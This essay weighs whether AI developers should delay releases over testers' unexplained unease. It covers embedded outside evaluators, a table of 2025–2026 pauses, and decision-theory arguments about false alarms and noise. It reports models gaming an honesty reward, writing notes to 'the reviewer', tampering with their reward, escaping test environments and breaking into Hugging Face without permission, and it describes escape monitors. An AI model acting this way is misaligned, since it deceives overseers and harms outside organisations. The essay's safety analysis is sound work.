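There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI has kept its promise, partly because outsiders see only the models a company releases and would not normally learn of a launch blocked by a tester's doubt. OpenAI did publish separate safety results for an August update to a later model, GPT-5.6, covering subjects such as mental health and, for the first time, dedicated tests of how its models behave with users under 18. That fits its promise to tell people more about smaller updates, and it closes some gaps in the list of tests. But the results don't show what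 happens when the tests look good and a tester still objects. OpenAI could show this fairly easily by publishing, for each release, how many testers it asked, how many felt that something was off, and what it did in response.

Formal channels for staff concerns are mostly designed for people who already have evidence. SB 53, a Californian law of 2025, required large AI developers to let certain safety staff report dangers anonymously within the company, but it covered employees who had reason to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger. A tester who can say only that a model feels off has nothing specific to report, and may not want to sound like a whistleblower over what could be a matter of style. That tester needs something much more routine, closer to the daily question on a hospital ward.

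### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in outsiders who could take an independent second look. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) had described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI had also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates. But outsiders who test a model for a few days can learn little about what is normal for it.

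Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons for working inside the company. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that a model can do serious damage there long before its release. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to worrying behaviour, which an outsider with access only to the finished model cannot observe.

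Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

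According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for attempts by models to subvert the company's controls, both during training and when staff use the models internally, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
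- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it will ask how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

Transluce's task is the closest to OpenAI's problem with HH because it involves looking for faults that the existing tests would miss. Six weeks may be enough to find gaps in a set of tests, but it is a short time to learn how a series of models normally behaves.

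NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. A narrow scope matters particularly for unease because an assessor confined to one set of questions is less likely to discover a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

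Giving these evaluators access does not settle whether they may report an impression they cannot yet prove. The nearest precedent is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted evidence. It added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

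So an evaluator can publish a judgement without publishing its grounds. In METR's case Anthropic's staff had seen the grounds, whereas an uneasy evaluator may have none. A company's right to redact confidential information seems to give it no obvious reason to remove a sentence such as "two of our six staff felt that something was wrong and could not say what", which contains no secret. Apollo's agreement also allows it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", so it could at least say that it had too little time or access to follow up a doubt.

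An evaluator's own caution may be the greater obstacle. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for supporting a strong claim with weak evidence, and an organisation that holds others to that standard will hesitate to publish a feeling. Publishing it would be easier if every assessment had to state how many evaluators felt unease they could not explain, even when the number was zero. The company's release officer would need that number before the launch, since a report published afterwards can't delay it.

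## Why AI developers held back models in 2025 and 2026

The reasons AI companies give for holding back models are the best public evidence of why they do so, at least until evaluators publish how often they feel uneasy about a model. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed at least ten decisions to delay, restrict or stop work on a model. The table lists each decision with the company's stated reason.

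| Date | Decision | Stated trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards | A threshold it could not rule out |
| **February 2026** | Anthropic discards three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training | Odd behaviour during training |
| **February 2026** | Anthropic reviews Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wide internal use | Early signs of great ability |
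| **April 2026** | Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month | Faults appearing faster than staff could fix them |
| **April 2026** | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release | Demonstrated skill in cybersecurity |
| **August 2026** | OpenAI restricts work on its Astra model and announces a two-week training pause | An incident, and a threshold it could not rule out |
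| **August 2026** | Anthropic discloses that it paused its riskier training for several weeks | Incidents |
| **September 2026** | OpenAI pauses training again | A further incident |
| **September 2026** | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor test results |
| **November 2026** | Anthropic postpones the training of its next model | Safety short of a new, higher standard |

### Dangers that a company cannot rule out

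Opus 4 scored below the cut-off in the weapons-planning trial, but Anthropic could not rule out the danger, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Its policy allowed it to apply the stricter standard and release the model before finishing the assessment.

OpenAI reasoned in the same way fifteen months later about Astra, then unreleased. Its policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and a few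 days of evaluations.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to slow down. The framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI acted as though Astra had reached that threshold, although it had established only that the model might have.

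A rule of this kind puts the burden of proof on the people who think a model is safe. Mowshowitz wanted the same for OpenAI's vibe checks, but the rule covers only dangers that the company has already named and given a threshold. The testers who disliked HH had no threshold for flattery to cite. The same degree of doubt could therefore stop work over a cyberattack risk but fail to stop the launch of a model that flatters users. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a major cyberattack could do far more damage, but some of it depends only on which dangers the policy's writers thought of.

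### Odd behaviour and failed tests

In February 2026, during Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits. Anthropic lost three days of training and changed the training tasks before continuing.

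Acting on a slight suspicion makes most sense when the response is quick, takes few resources and is easy to reverse, as this one was. But Anthropic's staff could already articulate their unease. They could show a colleague the notes, and they had a likely explanation: some of the training tasks included a reviewer, and the habit seemed to have carried over to the rest.

Anthropic also had a less specific worry about Mythos Preview. Early in training, the model looked likely to be very capable, and the company was concerned enough about what it might do to set aside 24 hours to review its alignment before staff could use it widely, which Anthropic had never done before. According to the system card, the review was meant to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. A day is long enough to find frequent faults, but probably too short to find rare ones.

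In April, Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model only to selected partners for defensive security work. The company attributed this largely to the model's skill in cybersecurity and wrote that its policy on catastrophic risk had not required the decision. This reason was clear, but it was outside the formal risk estimate. The four threats in Anthropic's February risk report did not include cyberattacks by users, so a company that considered only those threats could have released the model.

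OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a developer holding back a model because of test results. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company delayed the launch in late September. The model had done poorly on tests for deception and acting without permission, so no one had to defend an impression to stop the launch. This supports the view that the best remedy for an episode like HH is a better set of tests.

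Outsiders could not tell how bad the results were. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within "scope and authorisation". He took the phrase to mean that a model should do its task without exceeding its permissions. He also wanted independent oversight so that outsiders could learn how the company had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

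OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The release suggests that the company was satisfied with the new model, but doesn't show that it had removed the cause of the earlier faults. Barez had warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without fixing its cause. New tests, run on both models, would be much better evidence of whether the product had become safer between the two versions or had mainly improved its scores.

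### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026, both companies disclosed that models undergoing security tests had got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each run to decide which could resume.

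In August, OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its main reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, which had played no part in that incident. It added that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent.

Sam Altman explained the decision more broadly in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". OpenAI's leaders therefore attributed one pause to an incident, a threshold and a feeling. All three may have mattered, so a table with one column for triggers probably oversimplifies the decision.

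OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. The delay to the largest run fits her description better than the two-week pause does.

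The September pause is a reason to prefer her approach. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment, and that the improvements made after the Hugging Face incident had been insufficient. The first pause may still have removed many weaknesses, but a company can complete a sensible list of repairs and still miss a problem that was not on the list, much as it can pass every test and still release a model like HH.

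For automated alerts, OpenAI also decided in advance who bears the burden of proof when a doubt can't be resolved. If its monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring itself takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use.

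Anthropic was slower to disclose its own pauses. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 31 August it revealed that it had stopped some security evaluations and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* quotes the company as saying it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. The two statements can be reconciled, since the company was adding missing safeguards, but anyone who read only the first could easily have concluded that nothing needed to stop.

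During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor to detect attempts to escape a training environment. By the end of August, the company had resumed most of the training, but some of the riskiest tasks remained on hold until a person could check them or the monitor was improved.

An earlier pause helped Anthropic find and fix faulty training tasks. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them, and some rewarded models for cheating. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for roughly a month while staff rebuilt the software and the review process, but it did not have to stop training. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken instructions or rewards for cheating, and put them back only after fixing them.

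To see how such tasks affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real examples that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. The same model before the extra training, and several of the company's public models, did not behave nearly as badly. The experiment is a good reason to remove such tasks, but it does not measure how much harm the freeze prevented, because they make up a much smaller share of ordinary training.

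Anthropic's reviewers had also mistaken some automated warnings about faulty training tasks for false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company has since been tightening its criteria for dismissing such warnings. If busy reviewers dismiss software warnings about identifiable tasks, they are unlikely to take a colleague's unexplained impression more seriously.

Anthropic also failed to predict from its pre-release checks how badly its models would behave in the incidents. It later wrote that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had described milder forms of the same faults in earlier system cards, so staff had noticed the behaviour but underestimated what it could lead to.

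### A delay before training began

When the companies announced their summer pauses, a commentator known as Roon, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed them but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before models had escaped anyone's control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that he described as proactive.

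Anthropic delayed both training and releases, but the six-week figure applies only to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Some headlines called this a pause in the model's release. A later start to training would normally postpone the release too, but Anthropic had also held back releases directly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) includes paused launches among the voluntary measures that Amodei described, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused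 the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei attributed the delay to the company's decision to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay. He had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI's abilities were improving too fast for risk prevention to keep up.

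This decision comes closest to resting on a general sense that safety was falling behind. It still was not unarticulated unease, because Amodei named two things that needed work, the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. In his explanation, he did not say how far short the company was or estimate the probability of harm. The concern was about whether Anthropic was ready to build the model, which did not exist yet, so nobody could have felt that something was wrong with the model itself.

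In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". Postponing pretraining is a stronger precaution because it doesn't wait for something to look wrong. It can also be easier, since before training starts a company has no finished model for customers to demand and no launch date to miss.

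Even so, Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company's shares nevertheless rose after the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. By the logic of Gan's model, these transfers may matter more than the exact length of the delay.

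Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. Because the 14-day wait is automatic, nobody has to justify it with evidence, and staff have time to form an impression and look into it. The wait would not have stopped HH, however, because it limits how the company uses a model in research, not when customers get it.

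### Where the testers' doubts went

According to the companies, none of the ten decisions was based on unarticulated unease alone. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and the November delay came closest, but in both cases Anthropic could say what it was worried about. The others followed a test result, an incident, a threshold or a fault that staff had already identified.

Unease may still have influenced these decisions. An engineer may have a bad feeling about a model, design a test because of it, and find a serious fault. The company would then rightly announce the fault, but it would not mention the feeling. The Astra decision relied partly on expert assessments, which may have included impressions the experts could not fully explain. The ten explanations show only the reasons companies were willing to give in public, and a manager can defend a failed test much more easily than a colleague's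 hunch. Small delays may also be missing, since a company has no particular reason to announce that it spent three extra days on a tester's doubt.

Doubts that managers overrode are even less likely to become public, and the objections to HH became public only because the launch went badly. The record is therefore missing most cases in which a company released a model despite such doubts.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that some of their unreleased models were unsafe to release. These fears could have come from test results that outsiders have not seen, impressions formed while using the models, or both. Altman had said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", so some of the concern at OpenAI probably had identifiable grounds. Amodei published his essay six days after the Axios report, but he had been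 arguing for a slower pace since September, so the timing is weak evidence that the staff's fears prompted the delay.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. However, a company can more easily support a letter about the pace of the whole industry than an employee's objection to its next product. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable rather than ad hoc.

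If either company now releases one of the models that worried its staff and nothing visibly goes wrong, outsiders may never learn whether the staff changed their minds or their managers overruled them.

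## False alarms, paralysis and inconsistent decisions

The OpenAI and Anthropic staff who worried about unreleased models in November 2026 may have been right. But someone on a large staff is nearly always worried, so a company that stopped every time would release very little. If it stopped for some worries and ignored others just like them, its decisions would depend on luck.

### When every option carries a risk

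People usually defend heeding a vague warning by saying that it is better to be safe than sorry. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, examines this idea as a legal principle. Under a weak version of the principle, a lack of certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. Sunstein considers this a truism, but a useful one, because people sometimes demand certainty before they act. Under the strong version, a government must regulate any activity that might plausibly harm people or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.

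Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it gives no guidance, because regulation also creates risks. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. A ban on nuclear power prevents reactor accidents but probably leads a country to burn more coal. The principle therefore forbids every option, including not regulating.

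He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, and they notice a vivid danger more easily than the side effects of preventing it. Developers can easily make the same mistake when deciding whether to release a model. A journalist can find a person whose delusion a chatbot encouraged, but nobody can name the patients who would have benefited if a delayed release hadn't postponed a medical discovery by a month. A less careful rival may also use that month to take the lead.

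The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to rescue the principle. It isn't enough, argues Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, to require some minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, because the harms of the precaution may meet that minimum too. He instead requires the precaution to be proportionate, which he defines by two conditions:

- **Consistency:** the rule that justifies a precaution must not also count against that precaution.
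- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the first condition, people should prefer the less costly.

Steel's main example is climate policy. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers climate change a possible catastrophe because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax might reduce the world's output by 1–3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A rule against risking catastrophe therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

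The reviewer objects that Steel never says what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. He also worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times, because cautious scientists would report to regulators who then apply a cautious rule. An AI company could easily make this mistake. Suppose the true probability of harm is 1% and the company's threshold for delaying a release is 4.8%. To be safe, a tester doubles the probability, the evaluation team doubles it again, and the release officer halves the threshold to 2.4%. The officer then delays the release because the reported risk is 4%, although the true risk is below the original threshold.

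### A model that finds security flaws

A model that is very good at finding software flaws is a hard test for both arguments. Criminals could use it to break into hospitals, but hospitals could also use it to find and fix their flaws first. If its developer withholds it, criminals may get a similar model elsewhere before hospitals have fixed those flaws. Under the strong principle, the developer can't release the model or withhold it. It can't even share the model only with trusted defenders, because one of them might leak it.

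Steel's first condition rules out the simplest version of the principle, "do nothing that might lead to a catastrophic cyberattack", because withholding the model might lead to one too. The company could instead restrict an action only if tests show that it would give attackers a powerful new tool. This rule would restrict a public release if the model has broken into well-defended systems in tests. Unless the company has comparable evidence that attackers are about to get such a tool anyway, the rule would not restrict withholding the model, so it supports keeping the model from the public. The second condition favours giving the model to vetted defenders over locking it away, if doing so protects people about as well, because fewer of the benefits are lost.

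Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview in April 2026. By Steel's reasoning, such a restriction should not be permanent. If a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, keeping Mythos Preview from most defenders could do more harm than good.

Sunstein is right that "better safe than sorry" does not settle this case, but Steel shows that a more careful rule can. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Sunstein in effect proposes a graded response, in which weak evidence leads to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls.

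Under Steel's consistency condition, if one person's unarticulated unease is enough to stop a release, someone else's unease about delaying it is enough to stop the delay. A security manager might feel just as uneasy about leaving hospitals exposed for another month, and be just as unable to say why. Unease can still justify a precaution that nobody feels comparably uneasy about, such as having a colleague spend an afternoon with the model.

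### Twenty testers who are each wrong 2% of the time

Even if each tester rarely raises a false alarm, a large group can raise many. Suppose 20 testers try each model, and each wrongly objects to 2% of sound models, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects to a sound model is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of sound models draw at least one objection. With 50 testers, the share rises to 64%.

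A company that releases six sound models in a year would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. If every objection blocked a release until someone answered it, the company would soon have a queue of blocked models.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring more testers to object before it acts, but it will then miss more harmful models. Suppose each tester objects to 10% of harmful models and 2% of harmless ones, which gives a single tester's objection a likelihood ratio of 5.

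| Objections needed for a delay | Sound models delayed | Harmful models delayed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 33% | 88% | 2.6 |
| **Two** | 6% | 61% | 10 |
| **Three** | 0.7% | 32% | 46 |

If any one tester can block a release, an alarm from the group is weaker evidence than an objection from one tester chosen in advance (a likelihood ratio of 2.6 rather than 5), because any of the 20 testers could raise a false alarm. Requiring two objections makes an alarm much more informative, but it misses problems that only one tester objects to, a tradeoff many companies would accept.

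Real testers' judgments are not independent. If testers all reacted to the same harmless habits in models, their false objections would fall on the same few models, so fewer sound releases would draw any objection. But two or three objections would then be much weaker evidence than the table implies. To find out whether its testers are reacting to the same habits, the company must record who objected to what.

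### Alarm fatigue

Alarms in intensive care are frequent and mostly false. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in San Francisco over 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

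Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, accuracy ranged from 3.3% for alarms about an abnormally slow rhythm to 68.7% for those about ventricular fibrillation, which stops the heart from pumping. A nurse would be wrong to trust all these alarms equally, and a manager would be wrong to give a tester's doubts about tone the same weight as doubts about deception without checking how often each kind had proved right.

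Staff can stop noticing alarms that sound constantly. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

Frequent alarms may delay staff less when the alarm is serious. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones within 132 seconds. When there were ten more alarms an hour, staff took about two seconds longer to confirm low-severity alarms and less than a tenth of a second longer to confirm high-severity ones. These differences are small, but staff can confirm an alarm without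 looking at the patient. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said she would just silence an alarm that kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days.

The comparison with hospital monitors is loose, because managers at an AI company will never hear 187 objections a day. But they face a similar temptation to dismiss objections if most come to nothing. Anthropic's reviewers mistook some genuine warnings about faulty training tasks for false alarms. A tester whose last four doubts led nowhere may also keep the fifth private. The Swedish results support asking testers how serious they think a problem is, so that managers can respond quickly to the few grave concerns without treating every odd phrase as an emergency.

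### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which argued for release, noted OpenAI's admission that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI's worry was more specific than unarticulated unease because the company could name the harm, but it gave no estimate of how likely that harm was.

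Many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). EFF, a digital rights group, warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

The evidence OpenAI gathered in those nine months was mixed. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the samples. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced the model, so withholding it gave only limited protection. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes research that found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda,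 but it also reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version released in August (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

In 2025 OpenAI described the episode as an excess of caution. Its post *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden leap to human-level AI, and so practised for it by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the post as saying "disproportionate to their apparent power", so the company seems to have softened its wording.

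Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the 2019 discussions and rejects this account. He wrote on X that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considers the same approach the company now recommends. Nolan reports that Brundage also feared OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting. Seven weeks after her article, OpenAI launched HH over its testers' doubts. There is no evidence that the post influenced that decision, but the decision fits the attitude Brundage was worried about.

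The lack of misuse doesn't settle who was right. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller versions, so nobody can say what people would have done with the full model in February. Experience with GPT-3, its more capable successor, partly supported the worry. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Brundage co-wrote, reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. But political disinformation was less prominent than OpenAI had expected, and other misuse, such as promoting dubious medical products, was more prominent. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's answers to curb long propaganda articles, but this had little effect on violations of its rules.

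OpenAI was therefore roughly right that people would misuse text generators, but partly wrong about how. The evidence somewhat suggests that GPT-2 itself was not dangerous in 2019 and that the alarm was false. The false alarm did OpenAI little harm, because the company could release a smaller version at once and had a way to end the restriction.

### The same case and a different answer

Inconsistency is harder to notice than paralysis, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), described earlier as evidence that formulas are more consistent than people, also allows an estimate of how much inconsistency reduces accuracy. Goldberg used 29 clinicians' judgements of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. He measured accuracy as a correlation with the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.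 A formula fitted to each clinician's own judgements beat that clinician in 25 of 29 cases, but the margin was small, with an average score of 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas.

Goldberg's equation for a clinician's accuracy explains the gap. In simplified form, it is

clinician's accuracy = *m* × *s* + *e*

where *m* is the accuracy of the clinician's formula, *s* is how closely the clinician followed it, and *e* is the accuracy gained from departures that the formula cannot capture. With Goldberg's averages, this is roughly 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.045, or 0.28. By departing from their own formulas, the clinicians lost about 0.07 and won back about 0.045. They apparently did notice something real that the formulas missed, as an uneasy tester might, but random variation cost them more than the extra insight gained.

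A 2008 review of many similar studies, cited by Kahneman and Klein, strongly supported Goldberg's finding and the role of inconsistency in explaining it.

Insurance professionals can be even less consistent. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit in which an insurance company asked several underwriters to set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700. The employees who estimated the value of claims typically differed by 43%. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter was available. The company had not noticed because normally only one person priced each case.

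A vague standard for acting on unease would probably have the same effect. Under OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals, one release officer might delay a model when two testers find it odd, while another waits for five. If two equally flawed models each worried three testers, the first officer would delay one and the second officer would release the other.

A clear rule does not remove luck from these decisions either. In the earlier table, a company that requires two objections to delay a release delays 61% of harmful models. If it tested two equally harmful models separately, it would delay one and release the other 48% of the time (2 × 0.61 × 0.39). The company would apply the same rule both times, but the outcome would depend on which testers happened to notice something. Outsiders would see two similar models treated differently and might suspect favouritism.

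### Choices that leave a company worse off

A company can also be inconsistent over time. In an earlier example, it delayed a release on Monday and went ahead on Friday without having learned anything. This happens when its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it considers neither option better but doesn't consider them equally good either. If it thought releasing on Monday and holding the model back were exactly equal, it would think releasing four days late was worse than holding back, and would keep waiting. With an incomplete preference, the small loss from the delay isn't enough to make holding back the better option, so both Monday's and Friday's choices seem acceptable.

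Ambiguity aversion can cause a similar loss. An ambiguity-averse person prefers known odds to unknown ones, and may judge each option by its worst expected result across the probabilities they consider possible. Suppose, as before, that a harmful release causes a loss of 21 and a delay causes a loss of 1. The company knows that 4% of models like this one are harmful, so the expected loss from a release is 0.84. This is less than the loss from a delay, so the company plans to go ahead.

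First, though, it asks a tester whether the model seems more hesitant than its predecessor, as half of all new models do. Nobody knows whether hesitancy is a sign of concealment or of genuine care. If it is a sign of concealment, 7% of hesitant models and 1% of the others are harmful. If it is a sign of care, the figures are reversed.

Whether the tester answers yes or no, the probability of harm could then be anything from 1% to 7%. Philosophers call this widening of the range "dilation". The worst expected cost of release is now 0.07 × 21, or 1.47, so the company delays, at a cost of 1. Before asking, it knew that releasing the model would cost only 0.84 on average, so asking the question has made it worse off by its own standards.

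A tester's report that a model "feels different" could easily have this effect, because a difference may be an improvement. An ordinary Bayesian who thought both explanations equally likely would stay at 4% after either answer and release the model. An ambiguity-averse company can get the same result by deciding before it asks what it will do after each answer, and keeping to that plan. If the staff can't agree beforehand which answer would be bad news, the question can't help with this decision, although the answer may be worth recording for later.

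### Records, separate ratings and time limits

Keeping written records is the easiest way to guard against these reversals. If staff write down on Monday why they are delaying a model and what would end the delay, it is harder for the company to release the model on Friday for no new reason. Staff can also look up in the records how the company treated a similar model before. The European Commission likewise asks that a new measure be consistent with similar measures already taken, in guidance on precaution that Sunstein describes as generally sensible.

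A company could go further and run its own noise audit. It would give several release officers the same files from ten past releases, with the outcomes removed, and ask each officer which releases they would have delayed. Measuring how often the officers disagree takes an afternoon and doesn't require knowing which models were harmful. Measuring how often testers are right could take many years, because harmful releases are rare. However, an audit cannot find an error that all the officers share, so a company that ignored every doubt would still pass.

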